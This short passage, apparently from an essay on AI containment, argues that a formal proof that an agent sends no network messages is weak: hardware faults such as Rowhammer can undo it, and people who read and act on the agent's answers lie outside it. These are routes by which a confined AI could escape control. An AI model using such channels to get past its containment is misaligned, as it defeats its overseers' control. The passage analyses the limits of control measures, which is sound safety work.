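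Even this narrow proof would depend on the hardware, as Rowhammer shows. The agent also could not do any job that needs the internet. For the agent to be useful, people have to read its answers and act on them, and a proof about network messages does not cover what those people do.
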